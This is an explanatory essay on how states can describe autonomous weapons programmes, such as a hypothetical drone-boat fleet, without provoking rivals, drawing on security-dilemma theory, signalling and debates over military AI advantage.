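# How states can describe autonomous weapons programmes without provoking an AI arms race

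## Why announcing a weapon can prompt rivals to build their own

Governments that build autonomous weapons usually have to explain in public what the weapons are for, and rival governments read those explanations too. Suppose the defence minister of an imaginary country, Arland, announces a fleet of 5,000 autonomous drones "to deter aggression". Arland has no plan to attack anyone, but the generals in neighbouring Borland cannot know that. They see that the drones could cross the border, and within a year Borland orders its own. Arland's minister, who thought the announcement was harmless, then cites Borland's order as proof that Arland had always needed the drones.

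The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a person. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this definition depends on the human operator's role rather than on how advanced the machine is, and that international forums have not agreed on a definition. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts these weapons with semi-autonomous ones, such as today's precision-guided weapons. A drone that a pilot steers by video link all the way to its target is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, however sophisticated it is.

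The minister's word "deter" also has a fairly exact meaning, which is to persuade a rival not to attack by convincing it that the attack would fail or bring losses too great to accept. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a journal article on strategies of denial, follows Glenn Snyder's 1961 work in making the usual division of deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with losses far greater than anything it could win, such as the bombing of its cities. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, as a minefield does, or a force of drones that would wreck an invading column near the border.

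Reassurance addresses a different fear. It means persuading a rival that it faces no attack or coercion if it holds back. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, boils the message to an adversary down to "I mean you no harm." When reassurance fails, the result can be an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. (Scholars dispute whether the present competition in AI deserves that name.)

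### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation for why Borland would arm against a neighbour that means it no harm. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure.

The argument starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce promises between them. Inside a country, people can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have few measures of that kind, because forces that guard one country can usually hurt another. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that large could also cut off other countries' trade and colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers objected that Germany's new navy could only be a weapon aimed at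 Britain. They often overlooked that Britain could seize German colonies and merchant ships in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

Even if Borland believes what Arland's leaders say, they cannot bind their successors, and the drones may still be in service after today's leaders have left office. So Borland plans for what the drones could do. It buys its own, which gives Arland the same reasons to worry. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, although each would have been content to leave things as they were.

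Jervis argues that a government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too. It then takes a neighbour's objection as evidence of guilt, because an innocent neighbour would have no reason to object. He quotes the 1949 US Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was "aimed solely at armed aggression", and that any nation which felt targeted should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Arland's phrase "to deter aggression" creates the same problem. If the drones threaten only aggressors, Borland cannot object to them without seeming to admit that it plans aggression.

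Jervis did not think every arms build-up was a misunderstanding. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they believed the First World War had begun. That policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but Germany was not, and Jervis judged that the policy helped destroy Europe. Officials drafting an announcement about a weapon seldom know for certain whether a rival is content with what it has or intends to expand.

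### When new weapons alarm a rival most

The dilemma is much more severe in some periods than in others, and Jervis traced the difference to two variables. The first is whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. One way to measure this is by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

How far spending escalates depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar of its rival's spending. Suppose, hypothetically, that Arland spends $100 million on drones and that 60 cents of defence offsets each dollar. Borland restores its safety for $60 million. If Arland responds at the same rate, it spends $36 million, then Borland spends about $22 million, and the amounts shrink towards zero, with a combined total of $250 million. If offsetting a dollar instead takes $1.20, the responses rise to $120 million, $144 million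 and $173 million, and in this calculation they keep growing without limit.

An advantage for the attacker also matters in a crisis, because it gives even a peaceful state a reason to strike first. Governments act on what they believe about this advantage, and they can be wrong. Before 1914, Europe's leaders thought that attackers had a great advantage and armed and mobilised accordingly, but trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. By the same reasoning, an announcement that promises a battlefield breakthrough can do harm even if the weapon later disappoints, because it raises the rival's estimate of what an attack could achieve.

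The other variable is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If so, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its purchases become evidence of its intentions. Fortress guns are the clearest example of a defensive weapon because they cannot be used to invade another country. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advance. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this too sweeping and preferred the reply of the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that practical people could see that some things were clearly on one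 side or the other, even if no fine line could be drawn.

Together the two variables give four situations, which Jervis set out in a grid:

| | Attack has the edge | Defence has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defensive from offensive forces** | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors; arms races are likely | The dilemma persists, but peaceful states can often settle on levels of arms that both can live with |
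| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening others; aggression remains possible, but offensive purchases give warning | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

Europe before 1914 came close to the top-left cell of the grid, and Jervis thought the top-right cell fits most of history. He illustrated the theory with historical cases but did not test it against a full record of arms build-ups, so the grid is a better guide to the direction of the pressures on states than to what a particular rival will do.

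### Why autonomy is hard to judge from outside

Autonomous weapons usually belong in the upper row, because their autonomy lies largely in software. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a software layer above the individual drones that combines sensor feeds and assigns tasks. The paper predicts that this layer will eventually make its own decisions from detecting a target to striking it, in both attack and defence. The hardware reveals little more about how autonomous a weapon is. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, but nearly all of them still depend on human operators.

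Borland can use satellite photographs to count the drones on an Arland airfield, and engineers can estimate how far they fly. Neither method shows which targets the software would choose, or whether next month's update will change them. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, forecast that the shift of military capability into software could make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength, and so make miscalculation more likely. It also forecast that AI used in intelligence work could make military power easier to see. The paper warned that a government that fears its rival will field a system first may cut short its own testing, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry.

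Whether cheap drones favour attack or defence is a separate question, and Jervis's experience with a similar one is a reason to wait before answering it. After the 1973 war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles could destroy $500,000 tanks reliably enough to give defenders the advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to judge.

### Peaceful words and why officials need them

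An aggressor would also call its drones "purely defensive", so rivals may not believe Arland if it adds those words to its announcement. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler's arms programme had defensive motives. Chamberlain judged by the size of Germany's arsenal instead. He replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked what it could want more arms for.

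Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and nothing to break. A little arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows why it moves nobody. Say that Borland puts the chance that Arland is planning an attack at 30 percent. Peaceful and aggressive governments alike would call their drones defensive, so hearing the phrase leaves the estimate at 30 percent. Now Arland opens its drone bases to inspectors, a step that 80 percent of peaceful governments would take and only 20 percent of aggressive ones. Borland's estimate should fall to about 10 percent. The inspections are a costly signal: a statement or act that a state with other intentions would find too expensive to make or to break. (Scholars distinguish four kinds, according to when the cost falls and whether the state can recover it.)

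Pauly points out, however, that a leader has reason to keep a public promise if voters or rivals at home would punish the leader for breaking it. Public statements can also change what others believe about weapons, even when they are weak evidence of intentions. Jervis argued that other countries relied largely on the debate among Americans to judge whether a lead in nuclear missiles mattered, and that American officials could reduce the political value of such a lead by consistently calling it meaningless.

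Officials can rarely stay silent about a weapons programme, because they have to describe what they want to buy when they ask for money. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, according to CSIS, compared with a budget of $225 million when the group began in late 2025. Legislators ask about control as well as cost. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Allies want to hear that the weapons will help to defend them. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* adds that automation may make it harder for states to send and read signals of intent, so officials need to tell allies and adversaries how they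 divide the work between people and machines.

Deterrence also requires some disclosure. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that the attacker has to know what the defender can do. A state's drones, for example, cannot discourage a rival from invading if the rival doesn't know they exist.

### Making a threat and a promise together

Pauly explained the central difficulty to the newsletter of Harvard's Belfer Center with an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A guard who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot anyone who stops. Without that promise, an intruder has little reason to stop. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that both deterrence and demands that a rival change course need a credible threat and a credible assurance of restraint.

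A state powerful enough to punish a rival that attacks can also punish one that doesn't, so the strength that makes its threats credible also makes its promises of restraint harder to believe. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma, and finds that US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain on average thirteen times more threats than assurances. The count doesn't show whether more assurances would have changed any rival's behaviour. Pauly's detailed cases also concern pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programmes, which is a different demand from "do not attack".

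Denial is easier to combine with reassurance than punishment is. The American Interest notes that the defence acts only when an invader arrives, so the rival has little room to misread what would trigger it. But Arland gets this benefit only if Borland can see that the drones will stay on their own side of the border, and much of the evidence for that is hidden in the software. Words can help if they come with an act. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also told Kennedy that the Soviet leaders were of sound mind and understood that they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any American reason to strike first. Khrushchev was admitting a limit to his own power, which states seldom do when they announce new weapons.

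Arland's minister has to persuade Borland both that an attack would be unlikely to succeed and that Borland would be safe if it held back. The phrase "to deter aggression" addresses only the first point, so Borland has to guess at the second.

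## Describing what the weapon does and who controls it

Arland can reduce Borland's guesswork by describing the weapon itself. Suppose that Arland also plans to guard its main naval port with armed drone boats. A useful description would cover the mission, the type of target, the area and length of an operation, what people do before and during it, how someone can stop the boats, and how far testing has progressed. Each fact would help Borland judge whether the boats threaten it, but most would also help Borland defeat them in a war.

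### Why "autonomous" tells a rival so little

Calling a weapon "autonomous" doesn't explain any of this. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they complain that people use the term for anything from a cruise missile that can operate without GPS to a Terminator-like machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the technology and on how people choose to use it. They would rather people asked how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets.

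Some weapons have had much of that discretion for decades. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which protects ships, entered service in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. Arland's boats might work in much the same way, or they might hunt for days along a foreign coast, and the word "autonomous" would describe them in either case. The word also covers two kinds of software, a difference that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed in April 2026. Older systems follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas newer ones learn from data and can fail without warning in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

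Horowitz and Kahn also separate the weapon from the decisions that come before its use. Leaders decide to start an operation, commanders choose targets (sometimes with AI recommendations), and operators then use a weapon. They do not count software that recommends targets to a commander as a weapon system. A minister who groups this software with the boats makes the programme sound more autonomous than it is.

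Whether a weapon is labelled autonomous or semi-autonomous sometimes depends on orders that outsiders cannot see. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it should engage a target, so users in practice operated it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A military could drop that rule without changing the hardware. Horowitz described another borderline case in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Some Ukrainian weapons can continue to a target if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre, perhaps using a stored library of permitted targets.

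Adding "fully" to "autonomous" doesn't make the term clearer. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons". The public is uneasy about fully autonomous lethal force, so officials have a reason to promise that a new weapon isn't fully autonomous. But Borland can't tell what such a promise excludes.

### The facts a description can contain

The mission is the easiest fact to publish. If Arland says its boats are meant "to stop explosive drone boats from reaching ships in port", Borland learns which fight Arland is preparing for but little that it could exploit, since any navy protects its main port. (Naming one port may hint that others lack this protection.) The statement is also weak evidence, because Arland could say the same about boats it had built for raids. The other facts matter more if they limit what the boats could do, whatever their stated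 mission.

Borland can judge whether its people are at risk if it knows what type of target Arland's boats may attack. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships (ICRC 2026). If Arland's boats may fire only at craft with no crew, a mistake in peacetime is less likely to kill anyone, and the two governments can settle it more easily. Naming the class of target is enough for this purpose. If Arland also published how the software recognises a drone boat, Borland could disguise its own.

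Even when a target is named, it can be unclear what the weapon may attack. The Pentagon lets semi-autonomous weapons attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security asks whether the weapons may search the area for single tanks if the formation scatters before they arrive. Arland's description likewise needs to state whether a boat may chase intruders who split up and flee.

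Other governments could borrow the US Department of Defense's rule on area and duration. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to break off or get further input from an operator. A public description needs to give these limits in numbers. Suppose Arland announces that its boats will never fire more than five nautical miles from the harbour mouth. Borland then knows where its ships are safe, but also where it could gather a force out of reach. An outer limit still reveals less than a patrol route, which may cover a much smaller area.

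People can control a weapon before an operation by choosing its targets and area and deciding when to switch it on. During the operation, an operator might approve each target, watch and intervene if something goes wrong, or have no contact with the weapon. Many officials would call all of this "human control". Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that supervision can become rubber-stamping, because machines act faster than people can think and operators tend to trust them. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exception for time-critical defences. Arland's boats might well need that exception. Borland therefore learns little from "an operator supervises" unless Arland adds how long the operator has to act. But disclosing the exact figure would help an attacker work out how many boats to send at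 once.

An off switch that works by radio fails when an enemy jams the radio. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that militaries have the strongest reason to want autonomy where they expect to lose contact, and without contact nobody can recall the weapon. A description should therefore cover what happens when the link fails. Saying that the boats stop firing would reassure Borland's fishing crews, but it would also reveal to Borland's navy that jamming disarms the boats. Saying that the boats carry on would show the navy that jamming doesn't disarm them, but it would worry the crews. A timer inside each boat could limit the danger by disarming it without a radio signal, but the port would be unguarded once the time ran out.

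Borland can learn from the stage of testing whether it faces the boats this year or in five years, and when Arland is weakest. "Fully tested" means little unless Arland also says where and under what conditions, since a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of Russia or Germany. The place can also be a mild clue to intentions, because software trained and tested only in Arland's own harbours would be less dependable off Borland's coast. Borland would still have to take Arland's word for where the training data came from.

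### How standard phrases leave room for a state's own weapons

Governments often use a standard phrase about human control instead of stating these facts. The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify who must judge what, or when. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. That argument is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles leaves no time to approve each shot, while an attack on a distant base usually does. But a rival can't tell from the word "appropriate" how a particular weapon is controlled. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording when it rewrote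 the directive, instead of making it clearer.

The directive is firmer about approval. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. The Pentagon exempts some operator-supervised weapons that attack objects rather than people, such as those protecting a staffed base from a sudden or massed attack. Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Pentagon also refuses to discuss which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so a rival that reads the directive still cannot tell which weapons the Pentagon has approved.

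The wording may also be about to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Anyone who quotes the 2023 wording should check that it is still in force.

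A US Senate committee has drafted more exact requirements, though it kept the word "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Horowitz and Kahn cite this draft, with its dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", as a sign that Congress misunderstands the subject. Even so, an official drafting an announcement can use it as a list of questions that a rival is likely to ask.

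China leaves room for its own programmes by defining the forbidden weapon narrowly. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* examines the five traits of an "unacceptable" system that China listed in 2022. Such a system is lethal, allows no human intervention while it carries out its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves in ways that people do not control. China had used much the same list in 2018, when Lawfare called the characterisation very narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* explains the last trait as the ability to learn from interaction with the environment.

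The Lieber Institute reads the five traits as cumulative, so a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all of them. On this reading, a working off switch is enough to exempt a weapon from the ban. Militaries are unlikely to want a weapon they can't switch off, so China can support the ban while keeping almost any drone it might build. Weapons outside the ban need only "appropriate" human involvement, the same adjective the Pentagon uses.

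Government experts at the UN talks in Geneva agreed on broader wording on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that they described a combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by a human operator. "Capable" would seem to cover a drone like the Altius whatever orders its users give it. But in a network, different sensors may find targets on different days, so people cannot always tell in advance what belongs to the weapon. EJIL: Talk! adds that equipment that is not a weapon might count because it could feed data into an attack.

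Arland's boats would be classified differently under each definition. If they choose targets while an operator watches, they are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, though an American equivalent might well avoid the senior review. They would not be unacceptable under China's definition, because the operator can stop them. If they destroy only uncrewed craft, Arland could argue that the Geneva wording excludes them too, since it mentions loss of life. Borland would therefore learn almost nothing from an assurance that the boats "meet international standards".

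### What to reveal and what to conceal

Some vagueness protects secrets that Arland has good reason to keep. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long analysed how states choose between concealing and revealing a military capability. Revealing one may help a state in peacetime, for example by deterring a rival, but the rival can then look for a way to counter it, which may make it less useful in a war. The safest facts to reveal are therefore those the rival can do little about. Arland risks little by announcing that 40 boats guard the port, but it could lose the port if it also announced their radio frequencies.

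Concealment also has risks. If Arland doesn't disclose what stage testing has reached, Borland may assume that the boats are ready. That might help Arland in a crisis, but it also gives Borland a reason to order its own boats sooner.

Inspections between rivals pose a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help one side attack the other, so states may go without an agreement that both would have liked. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) discusses later work by Vaynman and a colleague on which technologies are hardest to monitor. These are technologies that are widely used in both the military and civilian sectors and look alike in both uses. Inspectors then need to see a great deal, and are likely to find military weaknesses in the process.

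Autonomy makes this trade-off especially awkward. To prove that the boats cannot fire outside the harbour, Arland might have to show Borland the code, which Borland could then use to work out how to fool them. A public description reveals less than an inspection, and Arland can make it safer by publishing limits, such as the farthest point at which a boat may fire, and keeping methods secret, such as how a boat distinguishes a drone from a fishing vessel.

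### When "defensive" is believable

Describing the boats as "defensive" is more believable if they lack something that an attack would need, and if Arland could add it only slowly and in plain view. Hickey similarly argues that the longer a civilian technology takes to convert to military use, the more easily others can tell it apart from military technology.

The boats could lack the range to reach Borland, for example if they can travel 60 nautical miles on a full tank and Borland's nearest port is 150 away. Borland's engineers can estimate the size of the tanks from photographs, and Arland would need months to refit the whole fleet. Software that keeps the boats near the harbour is much weaker evidence, because Arland could delete it overnight. A stated purpose is weaker still, because a rival can't observe intent. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence, for instance, depends on how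 the Pentagon intends to use a weapon.

### One drone boat, described twice

A hurried press office might write this:

> "Arland is introducing a state-of-the-art fleet of autonomous boats. The system is purely defensive and will remain under appropriate human control at all times."

Every word could be true of a boat that never leaves port, and also of one that waits off Borland's coast for an order to attack. A more precise version might read:

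> "Arland will station 40 armed drone boats at its naval port of Karsund to stop explosive drone boats from reaching ships at anchor. They will fire only at craft with no crew, and only within five nautical miles of the harbour mouth. The duty officer must switch on the firing mode, which shuts off after 30 minutes unless the officer renews it. In that mode the boats choose and engage targets themselves, while an operator on shore watches and can halt any or all of them. A boat that loses contact with the shore stops firing and returns to port. The boats can travel 60 nautical miles on a full tank. They are in trials at Karsund and will not enter service until the trials end."

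This version states that the boats choose their own targets. It leaves out the sensors, the radio frequencies, the patrol routes and the number of boats each operator watches. The sentence about losing contact does reveal a weakness. Arland could keep that sentence if guns on the quay also protect the port. Otherwise it might cut the sentence and accept Borland's suspicion.

Borland can check the number of boats, their base and their rough range, but it has to take most of the rest on trust. A sceptical official there could answer nearly every line:

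| What Arland states | What a sceptical rival could reply |
|---|---|
| The boats fire only at craft with no crew | The software may mistake a crewed boat for a drone, and an update could add new targets |
| They fire only within five nautical miles of the harbour mouth | The limit is in the software, where nobody outside Arland can check it |
| An operator watches and can halt them | In a massed attack the operator may have only seconds, and may let everything through |
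| A boat that loses contact stops firing | Arland could change this setting on the first day of a war |
| They can travel 60 nautical miles | A larger ship could carry them close to Borland's ports |
| They are still in trials | The trials could end next month, and 40 boats could become 400 |

Even if Borland believed the whole statement, it would still have reason to worry about Arland's warships. They now have to stay near Karsund to protect it, and the boats would free them to sail elsewhere. Defensive weapons helped an attack in a similar way in 1973, when Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered its advance. More detail about the boats can't resolve Borland's worry, because it is about what Arland plans to do with the warships.

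## Saying how much military advantage the weapon gives

Arland's minister also has to say how much difference the boats will make. If the minister claims a military advantage to please Arland's legislators and allies, Borland will also hear how much weaker its own forces will be by comparison.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The minister could make at least six claims, each of which asserts more than the one before:

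| Claim | How Arland might word it | What Borland might do |
|---|---|---|
| We have it | "Arland has armed drone boats." | Guess what they are for, and perhaps assume the worst |
| It helps a defender hold out | "The boats make it harder to destroy our ships in port." | Give up on a quick raid, or look for another way in |
| It is enough for our defence | "Forty boats are enough to protect Karsund." | Watch whether Arland stops at forty |
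| We lead | "Arland leads the region in autonomous boats." | Try to catch up |
| We will dominate | "Arland will dominate the strait." | Build weapons to keep the strait open, and look for allies |
| It will be decisive | "The boats will decide any war at sea." | Start a crash programme, or consider striking before the boats are ready |

This order is based on reasoning about a rival's incentives rather than on tests with governments. It ranks claims by how much advantage a state says it has, which can differ from how much alarm they cause. If Arland says only that it has armed boats, Borland has to guess their purpose and may worry more than if Arland had said they protect ships in port.

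Calling a weapon "enough for our defence" usefully sets a limit. If Arland says that 40 boats are enough for Karsund and later orders 400, Borland knows that something has changed. But an official can undermine the claim by stretching it to "nothing can get through". A state with a perfect defence could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival may see that defence as a threat. For example, the political scientist James Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Russian worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that those defences cannot stop.

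Saying "We lead" shifts attention from Arland's safety to how it compares with Borland. No fixed number of boats can keep the claim true, because Arland has to buy more whenever Borland does. But Borland might respond by spying more on Arland instead of trying to overtake it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND points out that China might let American companies reach advanced AI first, spy on their work and hope to make better use of it.

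The minister's phrase "we will dominate" echoes the Pentagon's talk of AI "dominance" in January 2026. It describes what Arland means to do to others as well as how strong it is, because a state that dominates a strait decides who sails through it. "Decisive" is a stronger word, because a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on rivals. A government that expects a rival to gain such a lead has little reason to wait until it does.

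### Why a well-informed rival might still fight

Arland might not be able to calm Borland even by telling it everything, for reasons Fearon explained in 1995. War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. They may fail to reach one because each hides its weaknesses and exaggerates its strength. But they can also fail when both know all the facts, because the side that is growing stronger cannot commit to honouring the settlement later. Robert Powell developed this second explanation in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of a power shift that turns bargaining into conflict.

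Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Arland and Borland dispute an island worth 100, of which 10 comes from this year's fishing and 90 from later years. A war would settle ownership permanently and do 10 worth of damage to each side. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10). Any split that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both than war.

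Next year, however, new weapons will cut Borland's chance of winning to 20 percent. Fighting will then be worth only 8 to Borland (a fifth of the remaining 90, less 10), so Arland will have no reason to offer it much more than that. Even if Arland hands over this year's whole catch, Borland can count on only 18 if it waits, compared with 40 if it attacks now. Both governments know all these numbers, and both would be better off with an even split than with a war, but Arland cannot bind itself to keep to that split.

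A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the weapons cut Borland's chance only to 45 percent, fighting next year would still be worth 30.5 to it, and Arland could make up the difference from this year's catch. Claims of advantage are therefore dangerous mainly when they lead a rival to expect a large shift. A RAND study of preventive attacks, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, adds two conditions. The state considering an attack must expect a hostile rival to prey on it after the shift, and must believe that force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline.

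### When a boast starts a counter-programme

Most rivals have a cheaper option than war, which is to build similar weapons or find something that defeats them. A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows when Borland would choose such a counter-programme. Let *p* be the chance, in Borland's eyes, that Arland's advantage is real. Let *q* be the chance that Arland would use a real advantage to coerce Borland, and *L* the loss that Borland would then suffer. Assume that the counter-programme would prevent the whole loss, at a cost of *C*. Borland starts it if

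*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

With *L* at 100 and *C* at 15, three announcements have these results:

| What Arland does | *p* | *q* | Expected loss | Does Borland start a programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the weapon plainly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Boasts about its advantage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | Yes |
| Boasts, but also reassures Borland | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | No |

Here, reassurance keeps Arland's boast from prompting Borland to start the programme, but only up to a point. With *q* at 0.3, Borland starts the programme once *p* passes 0.5. If Borland were certain that the advantage was real, Arland would have to bring *q* down to 0.15, which would be hard for a government that has just boasted.

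A strong claim can also raise more than one of these numbers. "We will dominate" may raise both *p* and *q*, because it sounds like a plan. "Decisive" raises *L*, because Borland stands to lose its independence and not just a strait. Suppose Borland gives the claim only a one in ten chance of being true but puts the loss at 400. With *q* at 0.5, its expected loss is 20, which is enough for Borland to start a programme even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

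*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly distinguishes between strength and intentions. It separates guarantees that AI will not upset the balance of power, which would lower *p*, from guarantees that a stronger state will not threaten others' sovereignty, which would lower *q*. An official who cannot honestly play down a weapon can still try to lower *q*.

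This result depends heavily on the assumption that the counter-programme would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, then even after the boast it would bring Borland a benefit of 10 and cost 15, so Borland would do nothing. Real governments also don't know these numbers, and their defence ministries may want new weapons for reasons unrelated to a rival's programme.

A state loses much more by going to war than by building a counter-programme. Suppose that a preventive attack would mean a loss of 60 for Borland. The boast raised Borland's expected loss only to 20, so Borland would not attack. It would attack only if its expected loss were above 60, for example if it feared a loss of 400 with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.5, which gives 80. The minister's boast can therefore start an arms build-up without being alarming enough to start a war.

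### Whether AI could be decisive

Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever give one state a decisive military advantage. They argue mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work, rather than about weapons such as armed boats. But a minister who calls an autonomous weapon decisive invites rivals to think about the advantage that AGI might give one state.

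In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state with a monopoly on the most advanced AI could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and they expected rivals to act before that happened. They proposed a system modelled on nuclear deterrence. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance would face preventive sabotage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists ways that some people expect AI to give a state a decisive advantage, including cyberattacks that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation.

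Fearon thinks such an advantage is unlikely against a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, or stop every weapon that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. He points to North Korea, which has 7 percent as many people as the United States but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces.

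That argument is less reassuring to a state without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from such a state, and notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If Borland has no nuclear weapons, it has more reason to believe a boast about Arland's drones than China has to believe a boast about American drones.

Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, when nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They say people who speculate about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them.

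Even if an advantage looked decisive, rivals might not go to war to prevent it. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND examined six ways AI could lead to conflict, including preventive war. According to RAND's summary of their 2025 article, they judged none likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also put the probability of war low. They found an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. Ministers therefore have reason to be careful about saying "we lead", because a rival who believes the claim may fear that the leader will attack its laboratories to stay ahead.

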